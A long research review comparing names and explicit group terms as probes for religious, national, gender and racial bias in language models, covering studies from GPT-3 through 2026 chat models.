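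Names also increased violence in completions about Christians and Hindus, which prejudice against Muslims cannot explain. One likely reason is that "A Muslim walked into a" resembles the start of a joke, while a full name in the same place resembles the start of a crime report. In InstructGPT's completions, a man called Saqib Amir walked into a police station in Lahore and confessed to murder, and Jeffery D. Long, a scholar of religion, shot a cashier in California. A tester could check this explanation by also using the group term in the style of a news report, as in "A 34-year-old Muslim man walked into a".

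The violent stories differed by religion in content, not only in style. Of the 32 violent completions about Muslims, 13 involved terrorism and eight involved bombs, while none of the 17 about Christians and Hindus involved either. Violent stories about all three religions included armed robbery and criminals turning themselves in. These counts combine the three kinds of prompt, so they do not show whether names or group terms brought out the terrorism stereotype more.

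Hemmatian and Varshney also checked whether the model recognised the names, which few of the tests on Indian or Turkish names did. They trained a classifier to predict the religion in the prompt from each completion. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, was 0.85 to 0.87 for group terms and 0.79 to 0.85 for common names. InstructGPT therefore responded to something in the names, but it could have been ethnicity or region. For example, the classifier could link a story set in Lahore to a Muslim name even if the model had not associated the name with a religion. A completion that repeats the name would also help the classifier.

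### The result changed in ChatGPT

Hemmatian and Varshney suggested that OpenAI's retraining had mostly weakened links between groups and negative traits. In their account, a name would still elicit bias because the model could first associate it with Islam and then associate Islam with stereotypes that the retraining had left in place.

In *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023) repeated the comparison on ChatGPT. Names led to violent completions about as often as they had in InstructGPT. Group terms led to violent completions about Muslims much more often than in InstructGPT, though less often than Abid and colleagues had found in GPT-3. The abstract describes the bias as many times stronger whatever the form of the prompt, but the results section reports this increase only for group terms. The paper gives the rates only in a chart.

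Names elicited more bias than group terms in InstructGPT. The change in responses to group terms must therefore have narrowed this gap in ChatGPT. This fits the idea that training affects responses to the two probes separately, and it means that a ranking of the probes may not hold for the next version of a model. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) summarises this research as showing that bias with Muslim names outlasted the correction of explicit bias. That describes InstructGPT well, but explicit bias had returned in ChatGPT.

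### Recent tests that use both probes

*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that most of the models it tested showed less overall bias when people were given names typical of their group than when they were described explicitly. For Muslim men and women, it used Arabic and South Asian first names from earlier field experiments on discrimination. The overall result combines Muslims with other groups, such as White people, so it is not specific to religion. As with Indian names in multilingual BERT, the bias could be lower simply because the models identified people's groups less reliably from names.

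The names for non-binary Muslims in that study are Noor, Iman, Amal, Salam and Rida, which are also ordinary Arabic words. Salam means "peace" and Iman means "faith", so these names raise the same problem as the Turkish name Barış.

*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in leading models, uses both names and religious labels as probes. In one task, models write a short biography of "Tariq Hassan, a Muslim software engineer from Toronto". The versions for other religions change both the name and the religious term but keep the job and city, so any difference between the biographies could come from either. Another task, an analogy to complete, uses only group terms.

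Crossing the two probes would separate them. A tester could write each prompt with Tariq or with a name such as Adam, which Muslims, Christians and Jews all use, and include or leave out the word *Muslim*:

| | No religious term | With *Muslim* |
|---|---|---|
| Tariq | name only | both |
| Adam | neither | term only |

If adding *Muslim* changed the biographies of Adam but not those of Tariq, the model had probably already inferred Tariq's religion from his name. If it changed both equally, the model had inferred little about religion from the names, and any difference between the two men in the first column would more likely come from ethnicity. *MIRAGE* is a good source of names for this test because its annotators rated how typical each name was of each religion.

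In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. In one test of 2,500 loan applications, they added or changed only a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, so the finances stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

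Their example is an applicant called Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which they acknowledge is an unlikely combination. The mismatch helps isolate religion because the name and the ethnicity it suggests stay fixed. But the test is less realistic than one based on names, since everyone gives a name when applying for a loan and few people state their religion. A bank would learn more about how a model would treat its actual applicants from a test with names, although that test could not separate the effect of religion from that of ethnicity.

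This effect also favours religious minorities, whereas GPT-3's associations harmed Muslims. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend, and Arcuschin and colleagues tested minority religions in general, so the figure does not describe Muslims specifically. There seems to be no published test that compares Jewish names with the word *Jewish* on the same model and task.

### Religious practices as another probe

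Vedula and colleagues indicate religion by describing what people do, without using names or group terms. They adapted BBQ, a set of questions about two people that often can't be answered from the text given. If a passage does not reveal which of the two did something wrong, the right answer is "unknown", and a model that picks one of them may be relying on a stereotype. Their version calls the people Person A and Person B and adds a clue for each, such as "Person B prays namaz" (the Muslim daily prayer) or "Person A wears tilak" (a Hindu mark on the forehead).

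To test the clues, 110 annotators wrote down which group each one suggested, and 60 of the 140 candidates passed. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer when the text used *Muslim* or the name Mohammed but gave a stereotypical answer when it described someone who prays five times a day. Across the open models, indirect clues produced over six times as much bias as group terms in questions that did not give enough information to answer.

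That ratio covers age, gender, region, caste and social class as well as religion, and caste had by far the most bias. It also doesn't compare practices with names, because names appear only in the example, not in the main experiment. The format may also matter, since a separate sentence about prayer can look like a hint that the question depends on prayer. Vedula and colleagues included control prompts with irrelevant facts, such as owning a blue pen, to measure how much bias the format alone produced.

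Mentioning a religious practice, such as prayer, indicates religion more directly than a name does, but it describes only observant people. The label *Muslim* also includes people who never pray, and the name *Mohammed* can belong to someone who has left the faith. A model could therefore treat the practice, the label and the name differently without being inconsistent.

### Hindu and Muslim identity in Bengali

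Bengali should be a good language for comparing names and religious labels as probes, because most of its speakers are Muslim or Hindu and the two groups often use different names and everyday words. A 2023 dataset by Dipto Das and colleagues has 11,724 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they mention Hindus or Muslims. Another 1,200 sentences imply religion through common names and words for relatives.

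Das, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, used this dataset to audit 13 tools that rate how positive or negative a Bengali text is. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, then trained 38 models of their own. They combined 19 sets of training data with either multilingual BERT or BanglaBERT, a model made for Bengali. The table shows how many gave consistently higher ratings to each religion:

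| Tools or models | Higher for Hindus | Higher for Muslims | No consistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 existing tools | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 19 based on multilingual BERT | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| 19 based on BanglaBERT | 2 | 12 | 5 |

The direction of the bias often differs from that of the anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3. Das and colleagues note that online hate speech in Bangladesh targets Hindus and ethnic minorities, so *Hindu* may appear in more hostile text there. Training data alone does not determine the direction, since four of the 19 datasets led to higher ratings for one religion with multilingual BERT and for the other with BanglaBERT. The counts do not measure the size of the differences.

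Both audits combine sentences that use names with sentences that use group terms, so neither shows which kind revealed more religious bias. The totals mostly reflect group terms, because the researchers averaged samples of the 1,200 indirect sentences and added them to the far more numerous pairs with group terms.

One example suggests that combining the two kinds of sentence may hide a disagreement between them. Bengali Hindus usually call an elder sister *didi*, and Bengali Muslims usually call her *apa*. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first tool rated a sentence about talking to an elder sister 0.00003 with *didi* and 0.99 with *apa*. Over the whole dataset, however, it rated Muslim sentences lower than Hindu ones. The example could be a fluke. Separate totals for the two kinds of sentence would show whether the tool responds to them in opposite ways.

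Das and colleagues compared direct and indirect signals for nationality. Sentences that explicitly mentioned Bangladeshis or Indians received lower ratings than sentences that implied nationality through dialect, such as *pani* or *jol* for water. They left religion out of this comparison because the indirect sentences for religion came from templates and varied too little. The two sets of nationality sentences also covered different topics, which may explain some of the difference in ratings. For example, one explicit sentence describes a romantic comedy, and one dialect sentence describes water freezing in a glass.

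The closest thing to a direct comparison of religious terms and surnames in Bengali is still Mukherjee and colleagues' study of word vectors, in which religious terms gave a significant result and surnames did not. *Social Bias in Large Language Models For Bangla* (2024) used only the sentences with explicit terms from the Bengali dataset, so it cannot compare the two.

### How testers choose religious terms

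Group terms seem the obvious way to represent a religion, and researchers seldom explain why they chose them. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) examined 90 bias tests from 77 papers. In 71% of the tests, the researchers gave no reason for the words they used to represent groups, and in 20% they did not list the words. They were least likely to justify group terms. Only 18% of the tests went beyond group terms, pronouns and names to use features such as dialect.

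One of the tests used the terms *Jihad* and *Holy Trinity*, taken from an earlier dataset, to represent religion in general. The first often appears in reports of violence and the second is a point of Christian doctrine, so a difference in a model's results for the two terms would reveal little about how it treats Muslims and Christians. Less extreme terms have the same problem. *Islam* and *Muslims* are not interchangeable, because people may criticise the religion without prejudice against its members. Testers need to say whether they are testing for bias about the religion or its members before anyone can judge whether the words are suitable.

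Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also argue that group terms can reveal only how a model responds when a group is named explicitly, and miss bias that depends on subtler references. Names detect some of that bias, but researchers need to justify using them too, especially when they come from a list made for another country.

Researchers still use word lists for religion to check new training data. In *BhashaKritika*, Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) generated a large body of text in Indian languages and used WEAT to test it for bias by gender, caste, race, religion and region. They chose 18 to 20 terms per language by hand for each category and treated scores above about 1.0 as a sign of stronger stereotypes, although a high WEAT score need not mean a large difference.

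Methods that examine a model's internal vectors also depend on explicit terms. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied classifiers, which they call probes, that use these vectors to tell which group a text refers to. Researchers usually evaluate them on sentences that all state the group, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random text from one group than to a random text from the other. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

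Hai and Li derived how the AUC falls when only a share α of the texts contains an explicit marker and the rest carry no information about the group. If the classifier separates the marked texts perfectly, their formula simplifies to:

highest possible AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

The maximum AUC is 1 when every text has a marker, 0.755 when 30% do, and 0.595 when 10% do. In the experiments, the AUC was close to 1.0 when every sentence had a marker and between 0.55 and 0.75 on more realistic mixtures.

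Most everyday text does not state anyone's religion, so a near-perfect result with *Christian* or *Muslim* in every sentence would be weak evidence of how well a classifier could detect religion in job applications or emails. The formula treats a text without a marker as uninformative, but a name like Fatima makes it more likely, though not certain, that the person is Muslim.

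## Chat models in 2025 and 2026: replacing labels with names

Association tests like WEAT and SEAT need a model's vectors, which companies usually don't release for their chat models. Testers therefore ask the model a question and score its answer.

Chat models also get extra training to make their answers fairer and less offensive. This training may teach a model to be careful when a prompt mentions a group openly, as in "a Black man", but not when only a name such as *Tyrone* suggests the group. If so, names should reveal more bias than group terms, which this research often calls labels. InstructGPT's stories about people with Muslim names fit this prediction, but most later comparisons do not.

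### Models that pass the obvious tests

The idea that chat models hide their biases owes much to Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 questions from BBQ that the accompanying text does not answer, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a task modelled on the Implicit Association Test. The prompt lists words such as *wedding* and *office* in random order and tells the model to write either *Julia* or *Ben* after each one. The score is:

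bias = share of family words paired with Julia + share of career words paired with Ben − 1

A score of 1 means complete agreement with the stereotype, and 0 means no lean either way. Across the eight models, scores leaned towards the stereotype on 19 of 21 topics.

The task changed along with the labels, so this does not show that names reveal more bias than group terms. BBQ lets a model answer "unknown", while the association task forces a choice. Many of the association tests also used group terms, and on race these produced more bias than names did. The words *black* and *dark* produced the strongest bias, African and Arab names produced less, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none. In one example, GPT-4 paired *black* with all eight negative words and *white* with all eight positive ones, which would be unexpected if training had made it careful about every racial term. But the prompt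 never mentions people, so GPT-4 may have treated the words partly as colours.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated fifteen of these tests on newer models, with and without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Switching reasoning on lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which always reasons, scored 0.13, and GPT-4.1, which does not reason, scored 0.41, though these are different models. Reasoning hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

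The career/family test, which uses names, had the second-largest drop of the fifteen. So some models are cautious with names too when they reason before answering. Scores on the skin-tone test, which used words like *dark* and *light*, barely moved, perhaps because these words have many uses unrelated to people. Reasoning did not weaken associations in general, since it had no such effect on neutral words like *cause*, which people associate with bad things because they often appear next to words like *damage*.

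### Nationalities and names in BBQ

Replacing group terms with names in the same questions is a more direct test. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 58,492 questions about stereotypes, most of which use group terms. In one, an employer looks up the criminal records of two job candidates, an Italian and an African. The question is who was arrested over links to organised crime.

The ambiguous version stops there, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds the answer, for instance that the Italian spent three years in prison over a money laundering scheme. Each text also comes with an opposite question, such as who had only unpaid parking tickets. A model that picks the Italian for both questions is showing a general preference for that answer, not a stereotype about crime.

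*Obscured but Not Erased* (Pelosio, Batra and colleagues, 2025) replaced the 68 nationalities in the 3,080 questions about nationality with first names, using five women's and five men's names for each nationality. For example, an Indian family became Santhosh's family, and an Iraqi family became Hussein's family. Drawing the names at random three times produced 9,240 prompts.

The bias score starts with the answers other than "unknown" and measures how far they lean towards the stereotype:

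lean = 2 × (stereotypical answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

The lean is 1 if all these answers fit the stereotype, 0 if half of them do, and −1 if none do. For ambiguous questions, Pelosio and colleagues multiply it by the error rate, so a model that rarely guesses gets a low score:

ambiguous bias score = (1 − accuracy) × lean

They also introduced the error retention ratio, which measures how much of the error rate remains after the swap:

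error retention ratio = (1 − accuracy with names) / (1 − accuracy with nationalities)

GPT-4o answered 5.0% of the ambiguous questions wrongly with nationalities and 3.4% with names, so it retained 3.4/5.0, or 68%, of its error rate. The results for all six models, which date from 2024, were:

| Model | Errors, nationalities | Errors, names | Error retention | Bias, nationalities | Bias, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
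| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 3.4% | 0.68 | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 14.3% | 0.76 | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 17.8% | 11.6% | 0.65 | 0.107 | 0.035 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 61.9% | 59.4% | 0.96 | 0.290 | 0.091 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.5% | 6.4% | 0.67 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.1% | 14.8% | 0.92 | 0.057 | 0.027 |

Every model made fewer errors and showed less bias when names replaced the labels, the opposite of the prediction. Some of the models' training data may have included BBQ, but that would have helped them more with the original questions than with the new ones.

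Bias fell much more than errors did, because the remaining errors followed the stereotypes less closely. Per 1,000 ambiguous questions, GPT-4o gave about 42 wrong answers that fitted the stereotype and 8 that went against it when the questions used nationalities, and about 20 and 14 when they used names. Wrong answers would split more evenly like this if GPT-4o often failed to connect a name with the intended nationality. That would be understandable, since the British men's names include Noah and Oliver, which are just as common among Americans. Pelosio and colleagues acknowledge that many names are used in more than one country. Because of this overlap, their scores do not show whether the models were less biased or just less sure where people came from.

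The disambiguated questions, whose text contains the answer, offer weak evidence that nationalities make some models cautious. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro got between 2.7% and 4.0% of these questions wrong with nationalities, compared with less than 1% with names. Their bias scores were close to zero in both versions. Perhaps the models sometimes answered "unknown" instead of saying that the Italian was the criminal, even when the text said so. Counting the "unknown" answers among these errors would test this.

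### Gendered names and pronouns in hiring

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) compared the two probes for gender. They asked chat models to act as hiring managers and assess 120 real résumés, five from each of 24 fields. In separate prompts, the models rated each candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary.

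One experiment used 25 popular men's names, such as Jacob, and 25 popular women's names, such as Emily. The other used 25 names that both sexes share, such as Jordan and Casey, each followed by "(he/him)", "(she/her)" or "(they/them)". The pronouns are group terms, and because the same names appear with all three, what the names suggest about age, class and ethnicity stays the same. The first experiment lacks this control.

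The study tested Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of LLaMA 2. It tested GPT-4 only in the pronoun experiment. These models were already old when the study was published because it grew out of a 2024 thesis.

In both experiments, the models generally rated women as better qualified and were more likely to hire them, by 14.46% overall, but most offered women less money. In LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral, the pay gap was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. The largest gap was in Mistral's offers to consultants, where it offered women with "(she/her)" after their names 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all fields, Mistral's gap was under three cents.

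The appendix gives p-values for the difference between men and women under four versions of the prompt. For the six models that took part in both experiments, the number of results below 0.05 was:

| Question | Gendered names | Neutral names with pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Salary | 12 of 24 | 17 of 24 |

Each test compared about 3,000 answers for men with 3,000 for women, so neither probe had the advantage of a larger sample. Pronouns therefore revealed at least as much bias as names, which agrees with the BBQ results. However, few applicants write their pronouns on a résumé. Doing so may suggest something about their age or politics, and what it suggests may differ between men and women.

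### When caution turns into favour

Gerszberg and colleagues had expected the models to prefer men. They suggest that the models may overcompensate when a question seems to risk a biased answer. Some of the prompts meant to reduce bias asked the model to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion or to explain its answer. With one of these prompts, LLaMA 2 13B became up to three times as likely to hire women as men.

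Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, asked it to make 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. When the prompt stated race and gender, Claude 2 was more likely to decide in favour of women, non-binary people and people who were not white. When the prompt only implied race and gender through a name, the effect of race was much smaller, though still significant for every racial group except Black people.

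If a model favours groups that a prompt explicitly mentions, a test that counts any unequal treatment will find more bias with group terms than with given names, while a test that counts only harm to disadvantaged groups may find more with names. But explicit mention did not always lead to favourable treatment. Both versions of the prompt gave the person's age as a number, and in both, Claude 2 was less likely to decide in favour of people over 60.

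### Personas and user profiles

Researchers also ask chat models to answer as a member of a group, for example to simulate a survey. Naming a group in these prompts can amount to asking the model to portray it. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave five open models personas with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", or with a description, such as "a Hispanic woman", and had them write self-descriptions. Lutz and colleagues counted "marked words", which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of white people or men.

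Names produced fewer marked words than descriptions did, and smaller differences between groups. The largest contrast was in the language of the responses. All the prompts were in English, but when the person was described as Hispanic, three of the five models wrote between 70% and 99% of the self-descriptions in another language, according to an automatic classifier. When the prompts used Hispanic surnames instead, hardly any self-descriptions were in another language.

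Lutz and colleagues recommend, with reservations, using names to reduce stereotyping. But some of the improvement may come from models not recognizing the group a name was meant to suggest. The researchers chose the surname Jeanbaptiste to suggest a Black American, but one model described Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

The survey answers were a check on this, because a good simulation should reproduce real differences between groups. OLMo 2 7B came closest to real answers. Its average distance from them was 0.14 with names in every prompt format. With descriptions, the distance was also 0.14 in two formats, but 0.12 when the persona stated its race and gender in an interview. Random answers had a distance of 0.25. Names made the self-descriptions less stereotyped but did not make this model's survey answers more accurate.

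More often, a chat model answers a user who may or may not have revealed their group. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) collected more than ten million answers from seven models to questions on subjects such as health, law and salaries. They indicated the user's age, gender or race in six ways, and tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of a task and one of these characteristics. They found significant differences in 20 of the 24 combinations when users stated their group in their own message, but in only one when the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation, gave just the user's name.

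These two conditions also differ in position, and Weeber and colleagues think information in the user's message has more influence because it comes later. They also suggest that a model may treat "I am a woman" as a request for an answer tailored to women. If so, a large effect of group terms would partly be a response to that implied request. Users rarely state their race when asking about topics such as overtime pay, so these tests may exaggerate the differences users meet in practice.

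### Whether the model infers the group

Multilingual BERT may have scored low with Indian names only because it did not recognize them. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether a chat model infers the user's group and whether it then acts on that inference. The study puts names and group terms in the same place, a short note before the question, such as "User name is Tyrone" or "User is a Black male". It also rewrites the questions in African American English, or adds earlier conversations with Black or white users.

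The questions were requests for medical, salary or legal advice and included everything needed for an answer, so race should have made no difference. In a separate step, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models whether the user was Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt was meant to suggest a Black user. The figure for names is a range because the names came from three lists.

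| Model | Group term | Name | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 8.6–35.6% | 9.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 4.7–11.2% | 14.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.1% | about 0% | 0% |

Given earlier conversations, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" less than 2% of the time. It may sometimes have answered "unknown" out of caution when it could have made a good guess from the name. Still, the gap between group terms and names is very wide, even though the researchers chose the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender.

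Names also produced little or no average difference between Black and white users in the advice itself. The salary results suggest that this may be because models don't always infer race from a name. GPT-5.2 recommended asking for $1,239 more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white, and the race that the prompt was meant to suggest made no significant difference beyond that. The gap between users inferred to be Black and white was smaller in LLaMA ($427) and OLMo ($339). If GPT-5.2's advice changes only when it infers the user's race, and it infers race for 8.6% to 35.6% of Black names, the average effect of a Black name would be only about $110 to $440. A model's advice can therefore depend strongly on the race it infers and still seem almost neutral in a test with names.

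A model can also treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to them. OLMo never answered "Black" when the question was in African American English, yet the dialect changed its advice more than the other two models' advice. OLMo was presumably reacting to the wording itself. The same could happen with names if a model responds to a name's formality or rarity without linking it to a group.

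### Whether the model acts on it

To test the second step alone, the tester has to make sure the model knows the group. *Moral Safety in LLMs* does this with logic puzzles. The model decides an everyday moral dilemma in which one option is better for the person described, first without knowing the person's gender or race and then after learning it. In one condition the prompt states the gender or race, and in the other the model has to work it out from clues such as "A and B have the same gender."

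The researchers counted how often the new information changed the decision in the person's favor or against them. Averaged over models and groups, changes against the person were 4.4 percentage points more common with the hardest puzzles than with group terms, while changes in their favor were only 0.9 points more common. Nearly all the models solved more than 93% of these puzzles, and the result held when the researchers counted only the solved ones, so a failure to infer the group can't explain it.

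This is the best evidence that naming a group makes models more careful, but the puzzle may affect the decision in other ways. The researchers argue that a general disturbance would raise both kinds of change equally. That is true of random errors, but a hard puzzle might also make a model harsher towards everyone. Men and White people also lost out on average, which is hard to explain by training that protects disadvantaged groups. A puzzle about something irrelevant, such as which person owns which pet, would show how much of the effect comes from the puzzle.

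The average also hides differences between models. These are the results for women, in percent:

| Model | To her benefit, group term | To her benefit, puzzle | To her disadvantage, group term | To her disadvantage, puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.2 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

In Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the two newest of these models, hiding the group term reduced the favourable treatment of women but did not increase harmful decisions. Claude 2 changed in a similar way when names replaced group terms, but GPT-4o treated women more favourably when the puzzle hid the term. Each figure has a standard error of one to three points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

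"Net bias" is the rate of beneficial changes minus the rate of harmful ones, so a lower figure means less favourable treatment rather than greater fairness. Most of these models had a lower net bias when only a name suggested a person's group, as the caution hypothesis predicts.

In BBQ questions, models showed less bias with names than with group terms, but more with the indirect clues that Vedula and colleagues used, such as religious practices. The two tests covered different groups. Many of the names in the nationality test could also belong to people from several countries, whereas annotators had checked what the clues suggested. A fairer comparison would use names and descriptions for the same groups, ask each model which group it infers from them, and count only the cases where it infers the intended group.
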